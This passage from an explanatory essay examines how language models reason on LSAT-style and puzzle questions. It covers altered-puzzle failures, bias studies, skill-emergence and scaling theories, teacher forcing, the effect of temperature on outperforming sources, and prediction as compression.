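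In one puzzle, there are 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colors meet, both change to the third color. They can never all become the same color. For that to happen, two colors must both reach zero, and because a meeting changes the difference between any two colors by 0 or 3, some difference would have to start as a multiple of 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4. An altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and then all are maroon. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 correctly answered that this is possible, but it used the argument about remainders from the original puzzle instead of the simple pairing.

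| Model | Original puzzles | Easier versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Every model did worse on the easier versions. On 22 of the 97, o1 answered incorrectly by giving essentially the original solution. Malek and colleagues also kept the logic of 64 easy versions but changed the setting, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans. Accuracy rose from 50% to 59% for o1 and from 55% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models could solve some of these problems when the wording did not resemble a familiar puzzle.

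The same thing happens with the Linda problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that reads a question and returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 runs, but it answered an edited version with a different occupation and activist group incorrectly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%.

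Five hundred runs of one question test only that question, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more. Jev was wrong in 54% of runs, which is close to chance, but its answers weren't random. It was always right on eleven of the scenarios and always wrong on nine. On two others, swapping the order of the choices changed its answers from always wrong to always right. In 2023, Dorst saw GPT-4 pass the original question and fail a variant, and Jev, on sale in late 2026, does the same. But Jev doesn't write out any reasoning, so a reasoning model might do better on the same scenarios.

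### Is the Linda answer an error?

Some psychologists and philosophers deny that people who choose "feminist bank teller" reason badly. One reason is that in everyday speech "probable" can mean "plausible" or "in keeping with what we know", and the description of Linda fits a feminist bank teller better than a bank teller.

Dorst suggests that people also try to give informative answers, as they would in conversation. If a friend asks where a colleague has gone on holiday, "Italy" is often a more useful guess than "somewhere in Europe", even though it is less likely to be true. Someone willing to trade some accuracy for information will sometimes choose a detailed statement over a vaguer, safer one.

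Another defense of this error is that people reason with limited resources. Imannezhad and colleagues describe a theory in which people estimate a probability by calling a few cases to mind and then correcting for the small number. Suppose they add one imaginary case for the event and one against it. If an event has a true probability of 5% and they judge it from ten cases, their average estimate is (0.5 + 1)/12, or 12.5%. A conjunction with a true probability of 4% is harder to imagine, so they judge it from five cases, and their average estimate is (0.2 + 1)/7, or about 17%. They judge the conjunction more likely, even though their method is a sensible way to avoid extreme conclusions from a few memories.

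The main reply to the argument from everyday meaning is that people still commit the conjunction fallacy when the wording is clearer. Imannezhad and colleagues cite several studies that tried to rule out misreadings and still found the fallacy, and their own human data also support the reply. Their participants gave numbers, which left less room to read "likely" as "plausible". They also rated single states before they saw any combination, so nothing suggested that "Biden wins Ohio" meant "Biden wins only Ohio". They still committed the fallacy in more than half of their conjunction estimates. Some of this was probably inconsistency, since their estimates for the two candidates in a single state added up to a total that differed from 100% by an average of 25 points.

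Misreading can therefore explain only part of the human error. The argument from limited resources is stronger because it requires only that the method behind the final estimate be worth having, even though the estimate itself breaks a rule of probability. A wrong answer would then not by itself show that the person is irrational.

A model that has learned the looser, everyday meanings of "probable" could choose the feminist bank teller without having learned a false rule of probability. Its failure on the Linda problem would be less comparable to a wrong answer on the LSAT. This might explain some of Dorst's results with GPT-4, but it doesn't explain GPT-5's errors about the election well, because there the model gave a number for each event.

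### Which errors remain?

Models have largely stopped making the intuitive errors that people make on short trick questions. Jev answered nine questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test correctly in every run, including three with new wording. In *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of trick questions, models averaged 95.0% on those that exploit poor intuitions about growth, a common source of human error, but only 40.0% on those that depend on an unstated physical constraint. Some of the strongest models now show almost no belief bias, but others still show a lot.

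Models still make conjunction errors, though GPT-5 makes them much less often than people do. They also show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the sum of two dice before asking for a suitable prison sentence for a shoplifter. A sum of 9 instead of 3 added 0.3 months to the sentence. In the experiment with legal professionals that they adapted, the same two numbers made a difference of 2.5 months. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews conflicting research on anchoring. Two studies found less of it in reasoning models, while another found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were instructed to ignore the number.

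*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, on 30 test items, and found no reliable difference in overall bias. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam. Adding a red herring to the tasks cut the share of answers with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, and models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as the rest.

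*The Long Road to the Same Answer* also measured the direction of each bias. Except on anchoring, the models mostly overshot the neutral answer in the direction opposite to the human error, as if they were overcorrecting. Few people do this, and few apply the solution of a famous puzzle to an easier one they have never seen. Copying human reasoning cannot fully explain these errors, but knowing a lot of human writing about puzzles and biases might.

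## How could predicting words produce the ability to reason through a new question?

GPT-4's base model did almost as well on the LSAT as the post-trained version, so much of the ability seems to come from next-token prediction. The usual explanation is that some tokens are hard to predict without working out what the earlier text implies.

### The culprit's name

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in a March 2023 talk with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023, edited transcript). He described the last page of a detective novel, where the detective gathers everyone and announces that he will reveal who committed the crime. The next word is the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that a model must understand more of the novel to keep getting better at predicting that word.

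Suppose a model has to predict the culprit's name in a detective story with ten suspects. If it gives each suspect the same probability, its loss on the name is 2.3. If it has learned that the obvious suspect in such stories is usually innocent, it might give the culprit 30%, for a loss of 1.2. To reach 90% and a loss of 0.1, it would probably have to use the clues. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a model can lower its loss with shortcuts and lower it further by following the plot.

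The LSAT equivalent is the last line of a worked explanation. A study guide might discuss the library question like this:

> The librarian assumes that nothing else changed between March and April. But if people who used to go elsewhere suddenly had nowhere else to borrow books, they would have come to the town library with or without the laptops. The correct answer is

The next token is "B". A model that cannot connect the explanation to the choices assigns each of the five letters a 20% probability and has a loss of 1.6, while a model that assigns B 95% has a loss of 0.05. The explanation never mentions the closure in choice B, so the model has to match the two as descriptions of the same situation. Predicting the letter is harder when an answer key prints it before the explanation, because the model then has only the question as context.

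Researchers have found that networks learn to compute things the text does not state, because doing so helps them predict it. Sutskever described an early OpenAI experiment in which a small network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its internal units came to track whether the review was positive or negative. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a more recent finding from Anthropic that its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break by tracking how many characters the line already has and comparing this with the expected line length. Neither example amounts to solving an LSAT question, but both support Sutskever's more general claim, quoted in NVIDIA's account of the talk, *AI Opener* (2023), that a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

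Sutskever's argument is about what very good prediction would require, and training may stop well short of that. He said in the talk that the models' reasoning was not yet as good as some of their other abilities.

### Are people good at predicting tokens?

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever disputed the claim that a model trained to predict people can at best match them. He argued that a model which understood why people act as they do could work out what someone of much greater ability would do, even if no such person exists. His argument is speculative, but people are bad at the prediction task itself, so their performance doesn't set the limit on that task.

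In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in text from the web, seeing the correct token after each guess. Their average accuracy over 18,530 guesses was 29%. GPT-3 got 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many weights, beat every participant. Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

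Part of the gap may arise because models split text into tokens in a way unfamiliar to people. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In a second game, players estimated how likely one token was compared with another and again did worse than a small model. That result is less certain, because a player who is bad at stating probabilities would score poorly even with a good sense of what comes next.

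A model that already predicts text better than any person can still lower its loss, and some of the remaining improvement may require inference that the writer never had to do. For example, a mystery novelist knows who the culprit is from the start, but predicting the name before it is revealed requires working it out from the clues.

A model that predicts words better than people do does not necessarily reason better. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write more coherent text than GPT-2, although GPT-2 is better at predicting the next word. Writing takes only one good continuation, but predicting well requires weighing all the plausible ones, which is easier with knowledge such as how common each surname is.

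### New combinations of familiar skills

To answer the library question, a model has to recognize a claim about causes, keep two dates in order, know that people whose library has closed may use another one, and understand what it means to weaken an argument. The training text probably contains thousands of passages that require each skill, but perhaps none that requires all four. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical account of how a model could still combine them.

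They start from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to the measured loss of models of many sizes:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.61 stands for the entropy of language, the part of the loss that no model can remove. Increasing the training data from 100 billion tokens to a trillion reduces the last term from 0.34 to 0.18. This lowers the total loss by less than a tenth but removes almost half of the loss caused by limited data.

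Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings show up in the avoidable part of its loss. Their example is the classic sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person asked who feared violence is certain that it was the councilmen. A model that gives the two groups equal probability has a loss of 0.69 on that answer, all of it avoidable.

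Their theory rests on three assumptions:

- Understanding a piece of text takes several skills, and chance determines which skills occur together.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood a text, and its loss on them closely tracks its avoidable loss on ordinary text.
- The scaling law holds. The theory does not explain why training obeys it.

Texts combine skills at random, so a model that misunderstands only a small share of texts cannot be bad at many skills. If it were, it would misunderstand far more texts. The theorems can guarantee, for example, that for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on at most 16% of the texts that need that skill.

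The same reasoning extends to pairs of skills. If we join the texts in twos and count a double text as misunderstood when the model gets either half wrong, the error rate at most doubles. A larger model that makes half as many errors on single texts therefore does at least as well on double texts as the smaller model did on single ones. Each double text involves twice as many skills, which we can group into pairs, treating each pair as one skill. So halving the avoidable loss extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs. By the scaling law, this takes roughly ten times as many weights and tokens. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four, and a third to sets of eight.

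Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at each of them after 10 billion training tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at using most sets of eight skills together. There are more than 10²⁷ such sets, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them. If their assumptions hold, the model must be combining skills in ways that did not appear in its training text.

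The theory's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions, though. In real text, skills tend to occur in familiar groups, and a model might learn the common groups without being able to form new ones. The guarantees also cover only new texts of the same kind as the training text, and they allow a model to fail at some skills and combinations. Finally, the theory assumes that every test question has an answer people agree on, so it does not explain why a model would favor good reasoning when its training text also contains bad reasoning.

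Arora and Goyal's theory also implies that a model tends to master frequent skills sooner. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model learns separate units, called quanta, in order of usefulness, and that each unit is either learned or not. It also assumes that the k-th unit helps on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1). After the model has learned n units, the avoidable loss comes from the remaining units and is proportional to 1/n^α. The average loss therefore falls along a smooth curve even though the model learns each unit all at once.

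"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes networks trained on a dataset of 500 tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an even or odd number, and some tasks were much more common than others. As predicted, the networks learned individual tasks abruptly, mostly starting with the common ones, while the average loss fell smoothly.

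Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of real language models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it fell at several. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on several units, though Michaud and colleagues concede that it may be simpler to assume that learning is gradual. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

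They also treat the units as independent, which is unlikely for reasoning. A model can hardly judge whether a fact weakens an argument before it can tell what the argument concludes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model as an alternative, and argues that it fits published scaling results better in some cases. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews evidence, from copies of language models saved during training, that the models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. So a model may be late to learn a skill that the training text often calls for, if that skill depends on others.

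### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities. If so, no one could have predicted from GPT-2's answers that a later model would pass a law exam.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a question takes five steps, that the model gets each step right with the same probability, and that one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a right answer is then the step accuracy to the fifth power:

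| Accuracy on each step | Five-step question | Ten-step question |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% |

Between the first row and the last, the model improves by 28 points on each step and by 73 points on a five-step question. On ten-step questions, a model at 70% per step would look as though it lacked the ability altogether. (Real questions are less tidy. Some steps are harder than others, a model may catch its own mistake, and on a multiple-choice exam it may guess right.)

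A pass mark can have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises smoothly with model size, while the benchmark records only whether the score has passed a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 although nothing in the model changed abruptly. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted earlier results with continuous measures, but allowed that some real jumps might exist.

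Several later studies have looked for jumps that remain when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two large multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Accuracy began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The same was true of a continuous measure, the probability that the models gave to the right choice. This is weaker evidence of a jump than it seems, because if a question takes several steps, the probability of the right choice depends on all of them and can rise steeply while the accuracy of each step rises steadily.

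*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides better evidence by comparing training runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. On an addition task, the scores fell into clusters, even under a continuous measure. Models with the same design can therefore end up with quite different abilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time in small language models. Both studies used models far smaller than those that take the LSAT.

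Others doubt that the larger models gained new abilities at all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a study by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities combine memory, knowledge of language, and learning from examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is still contested whether abilities emerge suddenly.

The dispute matters more for forecasting than for explaining the LSAT scores. The LSAT gives no credit for partly correct reasoning, so gradual improvement on the steps would be enough for a large rise in the score. Both sides could also be partly right under Michaud and colleagues' theory, since a model may acquire individual skills abruptly while its average performance across many skills improves smoothly.

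### A task that next-token training fails to teach

A common objection to next-token predictors is that small errors add up. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that a model with such a low error rate has already learned the task, and could check its work and go back. The deeper problem, it argues, is that for some tasks next-token training fails to teach the model the task in the first place.

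The problem comes from teacher forcing. When a model is trained to predict the fifth token of an answer, it receives the correct first four tokens, whether or not it could have produced them. Those tokens can make the fifth easy to predict without the model learning to work out the answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this with a simple path-finding task. Several paths lead outward from a central point and never branch or meet. The model reads the connections in random order, along with the starting point and the goal, and has to write out the path. Here is a small example:

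> Connections: 8→3, 4→9, 2→7, 4→1, 9→2, 1→8. Start: 4. Goal: 3.

The answer is the path 4, 1, 8, 3. The only hard part is choosing 1 instead of 9 after the start, which can be done by working back from the goal, since 3 comes from 8 and 8 comes from 1. But in training, the model already has the correct 1 when it predicts 8. It only has to find the connection that starts with 1, and it can then predict 3 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

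The researchers trained several models on 200,000 of these puzzles until the models got every training example right. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models did about as well as random guessing, finding the right path half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. GPT-2 failed in this way even though it had been pretrained, and so did Mamba, a network that is not a transformer. When the researchers supplied a random first point, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, because they had learned to follow a path already started and had learned nothing about planning.

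Once the models can predict the other points with the trick, the first point is the only remaining source of information about how to plan. Suppose that finding it takes five operations in a row and that there are ten candidates for each. There are then 100,000 possible procedures, and one with four of the five operations right does no better than chance. Training works by small improvements, and a partly correct procedure offers none, so the models may never learn to predict the first point even though it remains in the training data.

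Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. When the models had to write the path backward from the goal, even those without pretraining could learn the task, because each point then follows directly from the one before and there is nothing to plan. In the second change, the researchers hid the correct earlier points during training so that the models could not use the trick. The models then learned to find the first point on some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the task became so hard that they could not fit even the training examples.

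The failure is fairly narrow. In an *FAQ* about the paper, Nagarajan agrees that existing language models can solve the puzzle, and that reinforcement learning or written-out reasoning could help a model solve it where next-token training had failed. He also expects the problem to disappear if the training puzzles vary in length, because the model could learn from the short ones the steps it needs for the long ones. Ordinary text varies greatly in this way, and its "paths" branch, so the trick would rarely work as perfectly as it does here.

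The result suggests that a model can learn much more from some LSAT explanations than from others. An answer key that gives "B" first is like the forward version of the puzzle, since the model has to do all the reasoning before it writes anything. If the explanation works through the intermediate steps and ends with "B", the model can learn those steps one at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work showing that some multi-step tasks can be learned only when the training text includes the steps.

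Bachmann and Nagarajan also suspect that teacher forcing affects fiction. A novelist may need to settle a character's backstory before writing the conflict it explains. A model trained on the finished novel is given both the conflict and the backstory before it predicts the resolution, so it may learn to resolve plots without learning to plan them. The two researchers say this would be hard to test. If they are right, a model could become good at naming the culprit at the end of Sutskever's detective novel and still be poor at planting the clues in the first chapter.

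## Do correct answers win because wrong answers disagree?

Arora and Goyal's theory does not explain why good reasoning should win over bad. One proposed explanation is that a question usually has many wrong answers and only one right one.

Suppose that 1,000 people take a five-choice exam. On each question, 200 of them know the answer and the other 800 guess at random. The right choice gets about 360 votes, and each wrong choice gets about 160. The average score is 36%, but someone who always picked the group's most common answer would get every question right, because the wrong answers are split among four choices.

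The same policy does badly on the Linda problem, where 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's students gave the same wrong answer. So a model that favors the most common answer would beat its sources on exam questions and repeat their error about Linda. This is the kind of account Dorst's argument requires, because one mechanism would explain both results.

### Temperature

A model that matches frequencies would be right on this exam 36% of the time. But the person running the model can sharpen its probabilities before drawing an answer. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

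p_T(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared, so the right choice gets 0.36² = 0.1296 and each wrong one gets 0.16² = 0.0256. The right choice's share is then 0.1296/(0.1296 + 4 × 0.0256), or 55.9%.

| Temperature | Accuracy on the exam question (36% right, 16% on each of four wrong choices) | Accuracy on the Linda problem (15% right, 85% wrong) |
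|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.5 | 55.9% | 3.0% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 0.1% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Settings below 1 are common. OpenAI used 0.6 for GPT-4's written exam answers, which would raise accuracy in the exam example to 49%.

Temperature works on one token at a time, so when answers are longer than a letter, a low temperature can favor a minority answer. Suppose 60% of writers give the right answer, split equally among three wordings that start with different words, while 40% give the wrong answer in a single wording. At a temperature near zero, the model starts the wrong answer because its first word has a 40% share, compared with 20% for each right wording. A majority vote over several complete answers avoids this. Ku notes that this method relies on correct reasoning being more likely to converge than incorrect reasoning. This is the scattered-error account applied to one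 model's answers instead of many people's.

### Chess players with a rating cap

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model that only imitates its sources can outperform the best of them. In their setting, every expert faces the same questions, each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer, and the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The model's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so at temperature T = 1 its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best one. Dorst's first premise can therefore be proved under these assumptions.

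In this setting, a model can outperform the best expert only if its temperature is lowered, and this works exactly when the model's most probable answers score higher than that expert does. In the simplest case, a single expert answers at random with probability ρ and correctly otherwise. If there are n possible answers and one is right, the expert gives the right one with probability (1 − ρ) + ρ/n and each wrong one with probability ρ/n, so the right answer is the most probable for any ρ below 1. (The exam example has ρ = 0.8 and n = 5.) Even if the expert guesses 99% of the time, a model trained on the expert's answers could get nearly everything right at a low enough temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for several experts who each know one area perfectly and guess elsewhere, provided that the test covers at least two of the areas.

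These proofs assume the guesses are uniformly random, but real mistakes are not. To test whether the effect holds without that assumption, the researchers trained small transformers on games from the chess site Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character of a game record, without being given the rules or shown a board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

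At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, well above the rating of anyone in their training data. They beat their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap.

A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder differently, no single blunder is common, and a low temperature removes most of them. The measurements fit this explanation. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by over 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%, so the most popular move was still usually not the best one.

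Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. Stronger players would then share more of their weaknesses. In positions that appeared more than 100 times in a sample of games, moves varied less when the cap was higher. But most middle-game positions appear only once, so this measure largely misses the part of the game where blunders may matter most. The two successful models finished close to 1500, so another possible explanation is that networks of this size, trained this way, cannot play much better than that whatever the cap.

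Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with up to 7 billion weights on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models answered better at lower temperatures. This supports the claim that sharpening removes errors, but it does not show that the models outperform the people who wrote their training text. They say their result offers no evidence of new abstract reasoning, and that extending the theory to reasoning would mean giving up its assumption that test conditions match those in training.

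### When the experts share a mistake

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write that in reality non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote will not always help. They distinguish three ways in which a model could outperform its sources:

- **Denoising** is the voting effect in the chess experiment.
- **Selection** occurs when people write mostly about what they know, so that experts supply most of the text on their own subject.
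- **Generalization** combines knowledge from different people to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

To test all three, they built a network of facts about fictional people, places and things, and simulated experts writing short paragraphs about them. A pretrained model could not already know these facts.

In the denoising test, each expert had a fixed chance of knowing each fact and otherwise believed a random falsehood of the same type, such as the wrong country. A GPT-2 model trained on paragraphs from 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to that of the experts. The number of experts mattered a great deal. With only five experts at this level, two or more would know a given fact just 26% of the time, so the truth would often tie with a falsehood.

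In the selection experiment, the experts knew some areas better than others and were more likely to write about those. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on enough experts reached nearly perfect accuracy, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their own areas. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, but their simulated experts still seem to have drawn their false beliefs independently, so the experiment leaves open how well selection works when many experts share the same error.

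Selection could still make the right answer to the Linda problem the more common one in the training text, because an answer's share of the text depends on how many documents give it, not on how many people believe it. Suppose that 15% of people know the right answer, and that they are 20 times as likely as everyone else to write about the problem. Right answers would then make up 3/(3 + 0.85), or 78%, of the answers in the text, and a low temperature would favor them. Selection would not help with Dorst's altered versions, because nobody writes about those.

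Generalization was the hardest. A question might ask for the capital of the country where someone was born, when one expert knew the country and another knew the capital. The researchers trained a Llama model with a billion weights on the separate facts and on 80,000 combinations of facts, each within one expert's knowledge. The model learned nearly all the separate facts, but it correctly answered only 34% of the questions that needed facts from two experts, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers were common. More varied wording in the paragraphs raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, accuracy passed 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this step turns one unfamiliar question into two familiar ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

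### Are there any votes on a new LSAT question?

The idea that correct answers win because wrong answers disagree is harder to apply to the LSAT than to a quiz on which people guess, because the LSAT's wrong choices are meant to be tempting and can draw many people to the same mistake. *Logical Reasoning and Its Challenges*, a page from the test-preparation company BARBRI, describes how the test's writers hide the right answer among appealing wrong ones, such as those that use an idea very similar to one in the passage.

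Suppose that 36% of people choose the right answer, 40% choose one tempting wrong answer, and 8% choose each of the other three. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises accuracy to 42%, because it removes the unpopular choices first. At 0.25 accuracy falls back to 39.5%, and near zero it is 0%. People find this question exactly as hard as the one in the first example, but a model that always picks the most popular answer will always get it wrong.

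Researchers could test this directly with pairs of LSAT questions that people get right equally often, one with scattered errors and one with a single popular wrong choice. If models succeed by voting, they should do much better on the question with scattered errors and usually pick the popular wrong choice on the other. If they do equally well on both, something else explains their scores. The strongest models in Ku's study got about 98% of questions right, so if voting alone explains their scores, the right choice must be the most popular one on nearly every question.

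The data for such a test exist, because LSAC collects statistics on every question it tries out. It revises or discards a question if a choice turns out to be ambiguous or misleading, which may well remove some questions on which a wrong choice is more popular than the right one. But LSAC's public statistics are mostly about scores. *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns* (Kelly and Morgan, 2026) gives a mean of 152.66 for the roughly 124,000 people who took the test in 2024–25, but we can't tell from an average score which wrong choices they made.

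A more basic problem is that the training text contains no answers to a new question, so a model can't count which answer is most common. At most, it could count how often each choice's subject comes up. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tried this on factual exam questions in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*. For each question, they retrieved the five Wikipedia passages most similar to the answer options taken together, matched each passage to the option it most resembled, and chose the option with the most passages. Then they repeated the search with the question included.

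| Question set | Random guessing | Search with the options only | Search with the question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, 3 options | 33.3% | 34.2% | 53.6% |
| Biopsychology, 4 options | 25.0% | 30.9% | 48.2% |
| Immunopharmacology, 4 options | 25.0% | 27.4% | 38.2% |
| School science, 4 options | 25.0% | 34.0% | 68.7% |

Counting passages beats guessing, often by a wide margin once the search includes the question. The count is only a rough vote, because a passage can resemble an option without endorsing it. The effect is far too weak to explain a score of 98%, even on questions about facts, and Zotos and colleagues expect it to be smaller on questions that require reasoning. All five choices in the library question are about libraries, laptops and the people who use them, so counting passages on each would do little to identify which one weakens the argument.

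If voting explains LSAT scores, the votes must be on the steps of an argument or on general rules. Many writers have noted, for example, that people whose library has closed will go to another one, and that an event can follow another without being caused by it. A model could favor the more common continuation at each step of an argument it has never seen. Small advantages at each step would then compound. Suppose a question takes five steps, and at each step the right continuation has a probability of 60% and four wrong ones have 10% each. At a temperature of 1, the model gets all five steps right 8% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it gets each step right 90% of the time and all five right 59% of the time.

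Applying the vote to reasoning steps instead of answers saves the account but makes it harder to test, because nobody has a list of the steps or a count of how often each appears in the training text. It also assumes that the model can recognize a familiar step in a new situation, which is the generalization that Abreu and colleagues found so difficult. And a popular bad rule would win as easily as a good one. "It happened afterward, so it happened because of it" is surely a common step in everyday argument, yet models do well on questions that test it. To explain this, a defender of the account would have to show that people who write about such arguments mostly get them right, or that the context of an exam changes which votes count.

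### Do models choose the same wrong answers as people?

A model that gives the most common answer should make the mistakes that most people make. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested this using records of students' answers to 3,202 four-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to reading comprehension. On average, 60.5% of students answered a question correctly. The models tested were Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

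When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, depending on the model. Picking at random among the three wrong choices would give 33%. The largest Qwen model matched the students most often, and it made 435 errors, compared with 1,781 for the smallest. This is roughly what the voting account predicts, since a model that improves should lose the errors it doesn't share with people before the ones it does. But the largest Qwen model still chose a less popular wrong answer in about four in ten of its errors.

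The match also depended on the format. These figures come from models that saw all four choices and answered with a letter. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each choice, the share fell to between 39% and 44%. The models' probabilities for the wrong choices correlated only modestly with students' preferences among them. The correlation was 0.28 to 0.37 for five of the larger models answering with letters, and 0.13 to 0.18 with the full text.

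Even a close match would not prove that a model had learned the error from people, because any system that takes the same shortcut may pick a wrong choice that repeats a phrase from the question or follows from skipping a step. A narrower test of the voting account is whether errors are concentrated on questions where a wrong choice was more popular than the right one. Liu and colleagues had the student data to check this but reported only which wrong choice the models picked.

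## Are correct rules easier to learn than errors?

The second explanation of the exam scores is that correct rules are easier to learn than errors. A model cannot find the most common answer to a new LSAT question in its training data, but it may have learned a rule from other questions that also applies to the new one. One rule of multiplication gives the right product for any two numbers, while people get products wrong in many unrelated ways. This argument usually treats prediction as a kind of compression.

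### Prediction as compression

A lossless compressor, such as a zip program, makes a file shorter without losing any information. It gives shorter codes to likelier content, so it needs some estimate of what is likely. A language model can supply this estimate as probabilities, and a method called arithmetic coding uses them to compress the text. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a segment as wide as its probability. It keeps the segment for the actual first token, divides that among the possible second tokens, and so on. The width of the final segment is the product of the actual tokens' probabilities, which is the probability p that the model gives the whole text. The compressed file is a binary number inside that segment. A narrower segment takes more digits to specify, and the file takes about −log₂ p bits.

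This is the training loss, measured in bits instead of natural logarithms. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that minimizing the loss also minimizes the length of the compressed text.

Suppose a body of text contains many multiplication problems, each answered once correctly and once incorrectly. The rule for multiplication might take 500 bits to write down, and the right answers then take no further bits. If the errors are random, with 16 equally likely ones for each problem, recording which one occurred takes 4 bits per problem. If the errors all come from one false rule, such as "multiply, then add ten", that rule might take 520 bits to write down, and the wrong answers then take no further bits either.

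| Number of problems | Right answers | Errors from one false rule | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 bits | 520 bits | 4,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 500 bits | 520 bits | 4,000,000 bits |

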